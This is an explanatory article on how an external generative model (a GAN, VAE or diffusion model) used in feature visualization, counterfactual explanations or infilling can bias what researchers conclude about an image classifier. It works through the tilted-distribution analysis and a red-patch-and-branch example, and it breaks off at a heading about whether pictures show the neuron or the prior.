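# How an external generative model can bias the interpretation of a classifier

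## Why generative models are used to explain classifiers

A classifier is a neural network that assigns labels to inputs. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assigns each picture to one of 1,000 categories, such as "freight car" or "dog sled". Its accuracy is easy to measure, but it is much harder to find out what it bases its answers on. One popular approach is to have a second network, a generative model, produce pictures to which the classifier responds strongly. These pictures depend on both networks. If they show snow around every dog sled, the snow may matter to the classifier, or the generative model may add snow around most sleds regardless of the classifier.

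Inside the classifier, a picture passes through a series of layers. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses "unit" for any piece of this machinery that someone might want to study: a single neuron, a channel (the same computation repeated at every position in the image), a whole layer, or the output for one class. The number that a unit produces for a given picture is its activation. At the very end the network computes one raw number $z_k$ per class, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities:

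$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because of how logits are converted to probabilities, the probability of "dog sled" can rise while its logit stays the same, if the other logits fall. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better-looking pictures by raising logits than by raising probabilities, and thought this might be why. The score is whichever of these numbers a researcher wants to explain, such as a class logit or the activation of one channel.

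### What happens when pixels can change freely

The simplest way to study a score is to find the pictures in a dataset that raise it most. But photographs contain more than one thing. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and the dataset may not contain a picture that would settle the question.

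So researchers build the picture instead. In activation maximization, also called feature visualization, they hold the classifier's weights fixed and search for the input $x$ that makes the score $s(x)$ as high as possible. Starting from random noise, a program computes how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

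$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial s(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. The procedure is much like training a network, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights.

Plain optimization can easily raise a classifier's output without producing a recognizable image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labels a bell pepper but that looks like fine-grained noise to a person. Starting from a photograph instead of noise tends to give an adversarial example, an input with alterations that people barely notice or cannot interpret but that strongly change the classifier's output. For example, a slightly altered photograph of a school bus is classified as "ostrich". CaffeNet's input is 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or about 155,000 numbers that can vary independently, and very few combinations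 of them look like anything. Olah and colleagues suspected that some common operations inside these networks also create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they did not fully understand the noise. Eight years later, *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports high-frequency artifacts from plain optimization.

Hand-made constraints help, such as penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the picture slightly at every step, or shifting and rotating it at random so that only patterns that survive the movement build up. The bell pepper picture then starts to contain pepper, but often as several fragments scattered over the frame. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the classifier learned only the shiny green skin, or whether it learned the whole vegetable and a search that changes pixels one by one is bad at assembling it. A generative model that produces only whole peppers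 would remove the fragments in either case, so a tidy picture of a pepper doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The generators and their three uses

A generative model learns from examples to produce new items that resemble them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and to rebuild the image from it. Decoding new codes then produces new images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the other network learns to tell these images from real ones. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images in small steps, so they can turn pure noise into a new image. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words in a sentence.

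When researchers train such a model separately from the classifier and use it to make the inputs in an explanation, it is an external generator. It supplies a prior, meaning whatever makes some inputs more likely than others to appear in an explanation before the classifier comes into play. (A smoothness penalty is a prior too, only a much cruder one.)

Activation maximization is the most direct use. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) chains two external generators. BERT fills the blanks in a template sentence, Stable Diffusion (a widely used text-to-image diffusion model) turns the sentence into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture. All three networks stay frozen, and the optimization adjusts only a short sequence of vectors in front of BERT's input until the pictures score highly. For the "dog sled" class of one classifier, *DEXTER* visualized the five most active features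 in the next-to-last layer, and none of the five includes a sled. In this case, there is also evidence that doesn't depend on the generators' pictures, because SalientImageNet, a dataset that records whether each class's top features are meaningful or incidental, classifies all five as spurious.

A counterfactual explanation is a modified version of an input that changes the classifier's decision and so reveals what the decision depends on. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) add noise to a photograph of mashed potato and use a diffusion model to remove the noise. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards a new class while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The result keeps the bowl but replaces the potato with guacamole. Invisible noise would also have changed the decision, but, as they point out, it would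 not show a user whether the classifier had picked up the right features. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives much the same reason for using a generative model. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals, which are meant to inform, from adversarial examples, which are meant to mislead, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

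To limit the generator's influence, Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that anything specific to guacamole would have to come from the classifier. This removes one source of bias, but the model still learned what pictures look like from ImageNet photographs. For ordinary classifiers, the method produced tiny, adversarial-looking changes until they added a third network, a classifier hardened against adversarial examples, to help steer the image generation.

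The remaining use is infilling. To measure how much part of a picture matters to a classifier, one removes that part and watches the score, but something has to fill the hole. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows that a gray filler can give misleading results. The classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832. A gray square over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, and graying out the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The classifier had learned from ordinary photographs, so it more likely fails on pictures with gray patches than relies on the background more than the car. With an inpainter, a generative model that fills holes with content to match the surroundings, the drops were mostly smaller, and the probability fell substantially only when the whole car disappeared.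 *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) had already described infilling as changing the question to which region would most change the output if plausible alternatives replaced it.

### The warning of 2017

Olah and colleagues placed feature visualization methods on a spectrum according to how strongly each constrains the picture. Without constraints, the result is adversarial noise. Penalties on high frequencies constrain the picture a little, random shifts and rotations somewhat more, and learned priors such as GANs a great deal. The far end of the spectrum uses real images from the dataset instead of synthesized ones. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic and closer to the images the network processes in use, but they also allow misleading correlations that weaker constraints avoid.

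A generator that has learned photographs thoroughly has also learned that birds sit on branches. Searching its outputs for images that raise a classifier's score is therefore close to searching the dataset, and when an image shows a bird on a branch, it is just as unclear which of the two raised the score. "Feature Visualization" reports that learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures, but that it can be "unclear what came from the model being visualized and what came from the prior".

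That sentence is the historical statement of the problem, but it is only a caution. The article does not measure how often a prior misleads anyone, and elsewhere it suggests that very strong generative models would make it principled to maximize class probabilities. Its own pictures also relied on priors. The researchers ran the search in a colour space they had adjusted to the statistics of the training images, and they randomly shifted, scaled and rotated the image at every step.

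Researchers still use generators this way. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) pairs a VAE with a diffusion model to make preferred images for both artificial and biological networks. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a network that predicts brain activity and avoided generators because a face-shaped picture might reflect what a GAN had learned about faces. They optimized the predicted response of the brain's face area without one and still got eye-like regions, nose ridges and jaw outlines, which therefore could not have come from a GAN. But the optimized picture drove the predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did, so the old problem of leaving the range of natural images remained.

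### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods for turning a picture of a nine into a seven, using a simple classifier of handwritten digits. One method produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the original nine, and another produced something like an adversarial example. The third, which searched the latent space of a VAE, produced by far the most convincing seven. The classifier labelled all three pictures as sevens with very high probability.

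All three therefore have fidelity, meaning that the classifier gives the stated output on the input shown. The VAE's seven has the best claim to plausibility, which means looking like real data. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the classifier itself relies on or has learned. The convincing seven does not establish faithfulness, because the VAE has learned what sevens look like but the classifier may not have. Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness formally, using the distribution of inputs that the classifier has learned for a class.

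Other papers define these terms differently, and sometimes an explanation that is faithful under one definition is unfaithful under another. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful when it concentrates on inputs that strongly activate the score. It treats closeness to natural images as a separate requirement, and its tilted distribution trades one against the other. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) makes plausibility part of fidelity. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) calls a counterfactual faithful if it is a realistic image, its near neighbours get the same label, and the change runs in the direction of the classifier's local decision boundary.

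Strong activation is weak evidence that a generated picture explains a classifier faithfully. Carnemolla and colleagues compared their optimized prompts with prompts that contained only the class label. For classes with meaningful top features, about 86% of the pictures generated from the label alone activated the target class, compared with 88% for the optimized prompts. Stable Diffusion can evidently draw a picture that the classifier recognizes without any guidance from the classifier, so a picture can activate the target class and still reveal little about which of its contents the classifier used.

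The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label means. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual for a smile classifier in which the mouth is unchanged and a watermark becomes more opaque. The study labels this counterfactual "false" because a watermark is not a smile. But if the classifier relies on the watermark, the counterfactual is faithful, and a picture with a new smile would be misleading. A generator that rarely produces watermarks could easily produce the smile. Bender and colleagues therefore prefer a low-quality picture that reveals the features the classifier uses to a high-quality one that does not. Improving one property also does not reliably improve the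 other. In controlled experiments with shortcuts, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training methods that made explanations more plausible less consistently improved how well they described the model's decisions.

### Contamination

Contamination is the part of an explanation that would change if someone replaced the generator but kept the same classifier. For example, when Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks there. Any score computed on the filled picture would include the classifier's response to the beaks the inpainter added.

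*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in image reconstruction. Content that varies strongly across equally plausible priors is "prior-supported", while content that stays the same when the prior changes and follows the observation is supported by evidence. Content can also fall anywhere between the two. The value of such a test depends on which replacement model is chosen. Agarwal and Nguyen also tried a newer version of their inpainter and found that their overall results hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but two versions of one model may well share assumptions, and the effects of those shared assumptions would remain after the swap and be mistaken for properties of the classifier.

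## How a generator's assumptions enter the explanation

Two things determine which pictures end up in an explanation: how highly the classifier scores a picture, and how likely the generator is to produce it. Zhou and colleagues worked out the trade-off mathematically. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces picture $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that $x$ appears in the explanation. The pictures in the explanation have to reach an average score of $m$. Subject to that, $q$ should stay as close to $p$ as possible, so that the pictures still look natural. (Zhou and colleagues start with $p$ as the distribution of natural images, then use a diffusion model to approximate it.) They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

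$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\bigl(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\bigr)$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The solution is the tilted distribution:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the classifier's score, $\beta$ sets how heavily the score counts, and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

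The proof is short. Take any $q$ that reaches the required average score, and write out its divergence from $q_\beta$:

$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \log Z(\beta)$$

$\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is at least $m$, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. Only the tilted distribution whose average score is exactly $m$ reaches this bound. Raising $\beta$ raises the average score, so each attainable $m$ above the generator's own average corresponds to one value of $\beta$. If the generator's ordinary pictures already average $m$ or more, $\beta = 0$ and $q = p$, so the classifier contributes nothing to the explanation.

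To compare two pictures, divide one probability by the other and take logarithms:

$$\log\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} = \log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} + \beta\,[s(x_1) - s(x_2)]$$

When two pictures have the same score, the last term disappears and the generator alone determines how often each one appears. A large enough difference in score can outweigh the generator. With $\beta = 5$, a picture that the generator produces 1,000 times less often than another needs a score about 1.4 higher to appear equally often.

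Real methods only approximate this distribution. To sample from it exactly, a diffusion model would need a correction at every noise level. That correction is generally intractable, so Zhou and colleagues' sampler, EnergyDPS, uses an estimate. The search procedure can therefore affect the images too. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is hard to tell whether a counterfactual for a medical scan reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's image prior or artifacts of the optimization.

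Avoiding generators doesn't avoid priors. Suppose a researcher penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels with a term $R(x)$ and searches for the picture that maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues point out that this picture is the most probable one under

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{-\lambda R(x)}\,e^{s(x)}$$

This is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ and $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ in place of $p(x)$. The penalty acts like a crude generator that mostly produces smooth pictures, and it can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* notes that penalizing high frequencies discourages real edges along with noise, so a unit that detects fine stripes might appear to detect something blurrier.

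### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores a picture 1 if it contains a red patch and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not there is a branch. Generator A learned from photographs in which red things are mostly birds and birds mostly sit on branches, so 90% of its pictures with a red patch also have a branch. Generator B produces red patches and branches as often as A does overall, but independently of each other. The table shows how often each kind of picture appears before and after tilting with $\beta = 5$, which multiplies the weight of every picture with a red patch by $e^5 \approx 148$.

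| Picture contains | Score | Generator A | A, tilted | Generator B | B, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch and branch | 1 | 9% | 84.9% | 3.9% | 36.8% |
| Red patch only | 1 | 1% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 57.5% |
| Branch only | 0 | 30% | 1.9% | 35.1% | 2.2% |
| Neither | 0 | 60% | 3.8% | 54.9% | 3.5% |
| **Any branch** | | **39%** | **87%** | **39%** | **39%** |

With generator A, the share of pictures containing branches rises from 39% to about 87%, so a viewer would reasonably conclude that the classifier responds to branches. With generator B, the share stays at 39%. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the difference of about 48 percentage points comes from the generator.

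Giving the score more weight doesn't remove the generator's bias. As $\beta$ grows, the share of branches under A approaches 90%, because tilting changes how many pictures have a high score but keeps the generator's ordinary mix among pictures with the same score.

Showing only the most probable picture makes matters worse. Under A, that picture has a red patch and a branch, so the 87% looks like a certainty. Under B, it has a red patch and no branch, so the opposite answer looks certain too. Zhou and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust single best pictures, which is that the most probable picture can look nothing like a typical one. In a standard bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the most probable point is the centre, but the chance that a random sample lands within half the typical distance of the centre is below $10^{-61}$.

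A researcher also can't tell from the pictures whether the branches came from the classifier or the generator. For example, a second classifier might give a red patch on a branch a score of 1.17, a red patch alone 0.64, a branch alone −0.03, and neither 0.02. This classifier does respond to branches. Paired with generator B, it produces the same mix of pictures, to within rounding, as the original classifier does with generator A. The formula depends only on the sum $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$, so changing the generator can always have the same effect as changing the score, provided that both generators can produce the same pictures. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs evidence besides the pictures, such as the classifier's scores on red patches with and without branches.

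### Pictures the generator rarely or never produces

If $p(x) = 0$, then $q(x) = 0$ whatever the score. For example, if the generator can't produce watermarks, none will appear in the explanation, even if the classifier depends heavily on them. A smoothness penalty doesn't rule out any input completely, because $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ is never exactly zero and a strong enough score can always outweigh it.

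A very small probability has nearly the same effect as zero. Suppose one generated picture in a million has a watermark, and that the watermark raises the score from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 5$, about one picture in 6,700 in the explanation has a watermark, so a researcher who looks at a few dozen will almost certainly miss it. Raising $\beta$ to about 13.8 would put a watermark in half the pictures, but it would also amplify anything else that raises the score, including any adversarial patterns the generator can produce.

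*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists missing objects, visual artifacts and inherited biases among the known failures of generators used for counterfactuals. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate model of natural images may miss evidence that looks unnatural but matters to the classifier. Audits are often looking for this kind of evidence. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a small change to a scan that has nothing to do with disease but still makes the classifier predict "disease". A generator trained on real scans might never make that change. It would be more likely to add a realistic tumour, which would probably also lead the classifier to predict "disease".

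Generators also favour typical inputs. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that classifiers built from diffusion models reliably recognize well-covered concepts, such as soap dispensers, but often fail on poorly covered ones, such as lotion, ducks and sinks. It attributes this to the diffusion training loss, which favours common cases. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) describes diffusion models as learning the data distribution well even for rare examples, unlike GANs. Both can be true, since a diffusion model can handle rare cases better than a GAN does and still handle them less well than common ones. Replacing a GAN with a diffusion model therefore probably reduces this bias in explanations without removing it.

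Which images are typical for a generator also depends on its training data. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, contrast a dog on a white background, which is rare only in a particular training set, with a stealth aircraft, which is rare in the world. If a classifier responds equally to dogs on grass and dogs on white backgrounds, a generator trained mostly on outdoor photographs will show dogs on grass, while one trained on a pet shop's catalogue might well show them on white backgrounds.

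### Attributes that occur together

The branches in the worked example appeared because the generator had learned that two attributes occur together. Such a learned association can also mislead a researcher who changes one attribute to measure its effect. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a GAN to alter attributes of faces, including youth and gray hair. If the generator adds gray hair whenever it makes a face older, and the classifier responds only to hair colour, the classifier will wrongly appear to respond to age.

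The paper's generator is trained using classifiers that predict both attributes, which encourages it to keep the two apart. But this only covers the attributes on the researcher's list. The method assumes that those attributes are independent of everything else in the picture, and the paper acknowledges that a generator learned from observations may not isolate concepts as intended. For example, if glasses were not on the list, changing age could still add or remove them.

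### Restrictions on the search

Some methods search only part of what the generator can produce. *DEXTER*, for example, controls Stable Diffusion through a text prompt, so it can only find distributions of pictures that some prompt produces. Zhou and colleagues prove a "prompt information bottleneck" theorem about such methods. Let $q_\beta$ be the tilted distribution with average score $m$, and let $q$ be any distribution that a prompt can produce and that has an average score of at least $m$. Then

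$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

The proof reuses the identity from the derivation of the tilted distribution. For any $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta)$$

and for $q_\beta$ itself the same identity gives $\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) = \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. Subtracting one from the other and using $\mathbb{E}_q[s] \ge m$ gives the result. In words, if no prompt can produce the ideal distribution, the explanation has to move further from the generator's natural output than the score requires, and the extra distance is at least the divergence between the explanation and the ideal.

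For example, red patches and branches are independent in generator B, but suppose that the only prompt that produces red patches is "robin", which also always produces a branch. Then every picture in the explanation has a branch, even though neither the classifier nor the generator as a whole links branches to red. This explanation's divergence from the generator is 3.24, compared with 1.96 for the unrestricted tilted distribution, and the divergence between the two explanations is 1.00. The inequality therefore holds, with a small gap because the prompt's average score is higher than required.

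The proof applies beyond prompts to any restricted family of distributions, such as those a researcher can reach by moving a GAN's latent code along a few chosen directions. The theorem doesn't give the size of the extra distance, which depends on the score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why prompts can work well for class outputs, which have names, and fail for internal units that respond to patterns without names. Removing the restriction doesn't make an explanation faithful, because it only brings back the tilted distribution, which with generator A still has branches in 87% of its pictures.

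Any other model that helps steer the search also biases the result. Zhou and colleagues show that if a second score $f(x)$ must also reach a set level, the solution becomes $p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)}$ up to a constant, where $\eta$ sets the weight of the second score. The hardened classifier that Augustin and colleagues added to their counterfactual method plays much the same role as $f$, so the resulting image can reflect the generator, the classifier being explained and the hardened classifier.

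### When both models learn from the same data

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* trains its generator on the same dataset as the classifier, and describes this practice as not uncommon and a potential cause of bias in explanations. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use an example about horses to explain why the practice is a problem for infilling.

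Suppose many horse photographs in a dataset carry a tag naming their source, and a classifier has learned to label a photograph "horse" based only on that tag. To find out what the classifier uses, a researcher keeps the horse, removes the rest of the photograph and fills the gap with a generative model. The generative model was trained on the same photographs, so it puts a tag back. The classifier still labels the photograph "horse", and the researcher concludes that the horse alone was enough to produce the label. If the generative model restores the tag in nine fills out of ten, the label will stay the same nine times out of ten, even though the classifier would mislabel every horse without a tag.

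Wäldchen and colleagues make the same point with the example of a ship. A classifier that relies only on water to recognize ships will pass the test, because an inpainter given a ship will draw water around it. This hides the very shortcuts the test is supposed to find, since the generator can usually reproduce a correlation that is strong enough for the classifier to exploit.

A generative model that fills in missing parts of an image can preserve correlations that hold only in the dataset. Random noise avoids this problem, but it also ignores real correlations between pixels and can create features that the original image never contained. Wäldchen and colleagues describe cutting a cat-shaped region out of a plain black image and filling everything around it with random noise. The classifier detects a cat because the noise ignores the fact that the surroundings of a black patch in a black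 image are probably black too, and so makes the cat's outline visible.

Both cases are illustrations, and Wäldchen and colleagues do not measure how often either occurs with real inpainters. Their solution avoids modelling the data. They train a classifier together with two programs that select features, one to help it and one to fool it, and use the results to bound how informative the selected features are. This requires training a new classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

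Training the generator on different data helps only if the new data lack the correlation. A new collection of horse photographs may well have no source tags, but ship photographs will still contain plenty of water.

### Why a better generator is not always the answer

Some contamination comes from a generator that models its data wrongly. For example, it may never produce watermarks even though the data contain them, or it may produce rare objects less often than they appear in the data. A more accurate generator would fix this.

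Generator A may have no such fault, since perhaps 90% of the red patches in the world's photographs do occur with branches. The 87% would then accurately describe high-scoring natural pictures but still be misleading about what raises the score. Improving the generator would not fix this, because it already represents a real correlation, but one that doesn't affect the classifier's score. The horse's source tag is an intermediate case, because a generator that restores the tag reproduces a pattern in the dataset that isn't true of horses in general.

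Some researchers want the generator to preserve such correlations. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train a generative model to reproduce the data distribution and to have a few latent factors that strongly influence the classifier's output. They consider it crucial to reproduce the data distribution because the explanation could otherwise combine attributes in ways that never occur in the data, and they see little value in such explanations. They give the example of telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

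That is a good argument against impossible combinations, but a red patch without a branch is only uncommon. It makes up 1% of generator A's output and 10% of its pictures with red patches, so a researcher could show it without leaving the data distribution. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method also requires its latent factors to be independent. If red patches and branches nearly always occur together, the easiest way to satisfy this may be to have one factor control both. Changing that factor would then change the classifier's output, but a viewer would see a red patch and a branch appear together and couldn't tell which one had affected the output. Methods that remove features involve a similar choice between filling the gap conditionally, which preserves correlations, and intervening, which breaks them.

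### Generative and discriminative models learn different biases

Two studies of generative classifiers suggest that generators and classifiers learn different things from the same data. If they learned the same things, a generator's contribution to an explanation might do little harm, because it would mostly repeat what the classifier had learned. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and picks the class under which the input is most probable. An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$ directly. Both studies compare how the two kinds of model use the same images, though neither is about explanations.

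In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on five datasets with known shortcuts or shifts between training and test data. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. On the group of pictures where each model did worst, the standard discriminative classifier was right 32.2% of the time and the generative classifier 79.4%. The generative approach also did best on the shifted or worst-group data in the other four datasets, though sometimes narrowly. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it scored 69.4%, while the best discriminative method scored 68.9%.

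Li and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of model has to learn. Once a discriminative classifier can label most of its training pictures correctly from the background, its errors on them are small, so training puts little pressure on it to learn about the birds. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, so it keeps learning about the birds as well. In a dataset of toxic comments, they found that the training signal from the majority of examples quickly vanished for the discriminative model but not for the generative one. Training a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label did not help. Its accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 35%, while a generative classifier with the same architecture reached 61.4%.

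Li and colleagues also used artificial data in which one feature predicts the label reliably, a shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 further features are noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the shortcut until it was trained on thousands. But when the reliable feature was made much noisier, linear discriminant analysis performed worse than logistic regression. They conclude that generative classifiers favour features that agree consistently with the label, whether or not those are the right ones.

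This makes the horse example more worrying, because a generator trained on those photographs would have to learn the animal as well as the tag. If it were used to generate pictures that the classifier labels "horse", it would produce complete horses, most of them with tags, and viewers would naturally notice the horses.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* Their method adds noise to a picture, has the model predict the noise under several candidate descriptions, and picks the description that gives the smallest error. They compared it with OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions directly and uses the same text encoder.

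One test showed Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP pictures of two differently coloured fruits or vegetables and asked for the colour of one of them. With natural colours, both models tended to name the colour of the wrong object. Shown a strawberry and a banana, for instance, a model with this bias picks "a yellow strawberry". Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the word "strawberry" already implying red, so that the model matches the colour word to the other object. Stable Diffusion made this error 64% of the time and OpenCLIP 87%, but the rates fell to 34% and 36% when the objects had unnatural colours, such as purple bananas. So Stable Diffusion relies on an object's usual colour, but less than OpenCLIP does. It also scored lower on the study's bias measure in all seven categories. For materials, though, it gave the right answer less often than OpenCLIP (7.9% against 25.9%), which the measure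 doesn't fully capture.

The order was reversed for backgrounds. Replacing the background with a conflicting texture lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy from 91.4% to 72.4%, but OpenCLIP's only from 97.5% to 90.1%. Large objects also misled Stable Diffusion more. Fathi and colleagues attribute both results to how the method adds up errors across the whole image, which gives large regions more weight.

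This seems to contradict the Waterbirds result, where the generative classifier was less misled by backgrounds, but differences in training could explain it. Li and colleagues trained their models on labelled examples of each class, so a model could learn which features were consistent within a class. Fathi and colleagues used a ready-made text-to-image model that had never been trained on the task. Which kind of model is more biased evidently depends on the task and the training, and there is no general reason to expect a generator's biases to match those of the classifier it is used to explain.

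Fathi and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to reconstruct a picture of a table and a round clock from the description "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table stayed much the same. If a researcher used an edit like this to test whether a classifier relies on the shape of tables, any change in the score could easily be due to the clock.

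## The case for a strong learned prior

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to use the strongest available generator to explain a classifier. An ImageNet classifier learns from about 1.3 million photographs, so training shapes its outputs only on pictures of that kind. Its response to something that looks like static is more or less accidental. A doctor who uses a classifier to read scans needs to know how it treats scans. A pattern of noise that raises the "tumour" score may interest someone worried about attacks, but it doesn't explain any diagnosis the classifier gives in ordinary use.

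People also have to be able to understand an explanation. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) describe the true goal of activation maximization as producing inputs that people can interpret. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so increasing the activation won't by itself make the picture clearer.

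Real photographs are natural and readable, but the researcher may not have the training data. A photograph also may not show which of its contents a unit responds to, as with the bird on a branch. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a synthesized picture is better evidence, because if a search for the "lawn mower" unit's preferred input produces grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. This inference holds only if the generator doesn't put grass under lawn mowers anyway, as generator A did with branches.

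Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a generator to search for failures on natural-looking pictures that no dataset contains and that nobody would think to describe in a prompt. They found that a diffusion model mostly keeps the search away from adversarial noise. They had expected this, because other researchers use diffusion models to remove such noise from pictures before classifying them, and an ordinary classifier combined with a diffusion model is fairly robust. But this robustness comes from the combination, so someone who sees only the clean pictures could easily think that the classifier itself is more robust than it is.

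### Searching a generator's code

Nguyen and colleagues' method, deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), uses a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to rebuild photographs from CaffeNet's activations. CaffeNet turns a photograph into a list of activations at each layer, and the generator receives the list from one layer, called the code. Its training has three goals. The rebuilt picture should match the original pixel by pixel, CaffeNet should compute similar features for both, and another network, trained against the generator as in a GAN, should be unable to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones.

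To visualize a unit $h$ in a network $\Phi$, the search works like ordinary activation maximization, except that it adjusts the code $y$ instead of the pixels. The generator turns the code into a picture $G(y)$, the network under study gives the activation $\Phi_h(G(y))$, and the program traces the gradient back through the picture and the generator to the code. With both networks fixed, it looks for

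$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \bigl(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\bigr)$$

The second term penalizes large codes, with a small weight of $\lambda = 0.005$. The program also clips every number in the code to between 0 and $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is that number's standard deviation across the codes of real photographs. The lower limit is zero because the layer never outputs negative numbers. Clipping keeps the search near codes that a photograph might produce, and it improved the pictures substantially. The tilted distribution describes this method only loosely, because the generator doesn't assign probabilities to pictures, and the penalty and clipping only partly substitute for $p(x)$.

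The choice of layer makes a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues visualized CaffeNet, generators for two of its earlier layers produced highly repeated fragments. Generators for two later layers produced coherent objects, and the one for a layer called fc6 produced the best pictures. The researchers suggest this is because each number in an early layer describes only a small patch, so the search has to tune the patches separately, with nothing to determine whether the whole picture contains one robin or four.

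The classifier stayed the same, so whether its preferred picture was a whole object or a scatter of parts depended on the generator. This is contamination by definition, although it may be harmless. As with the bell pepper, a tidy picture doesn't show whether CaffeNet had learned the whole object. Nguyen and colleagues had also chosen the search settings by looking for the best pictures.

They concluded that CaffeNet's output units capture much of an object's overall structure, contrary to an earlier suggestion that classifiers often learn only features such as colour and texture. This conclusion holds only if the structure comes from CaffeNet, so they tested whether it did.

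### Does the picture show the neuron or the prior?

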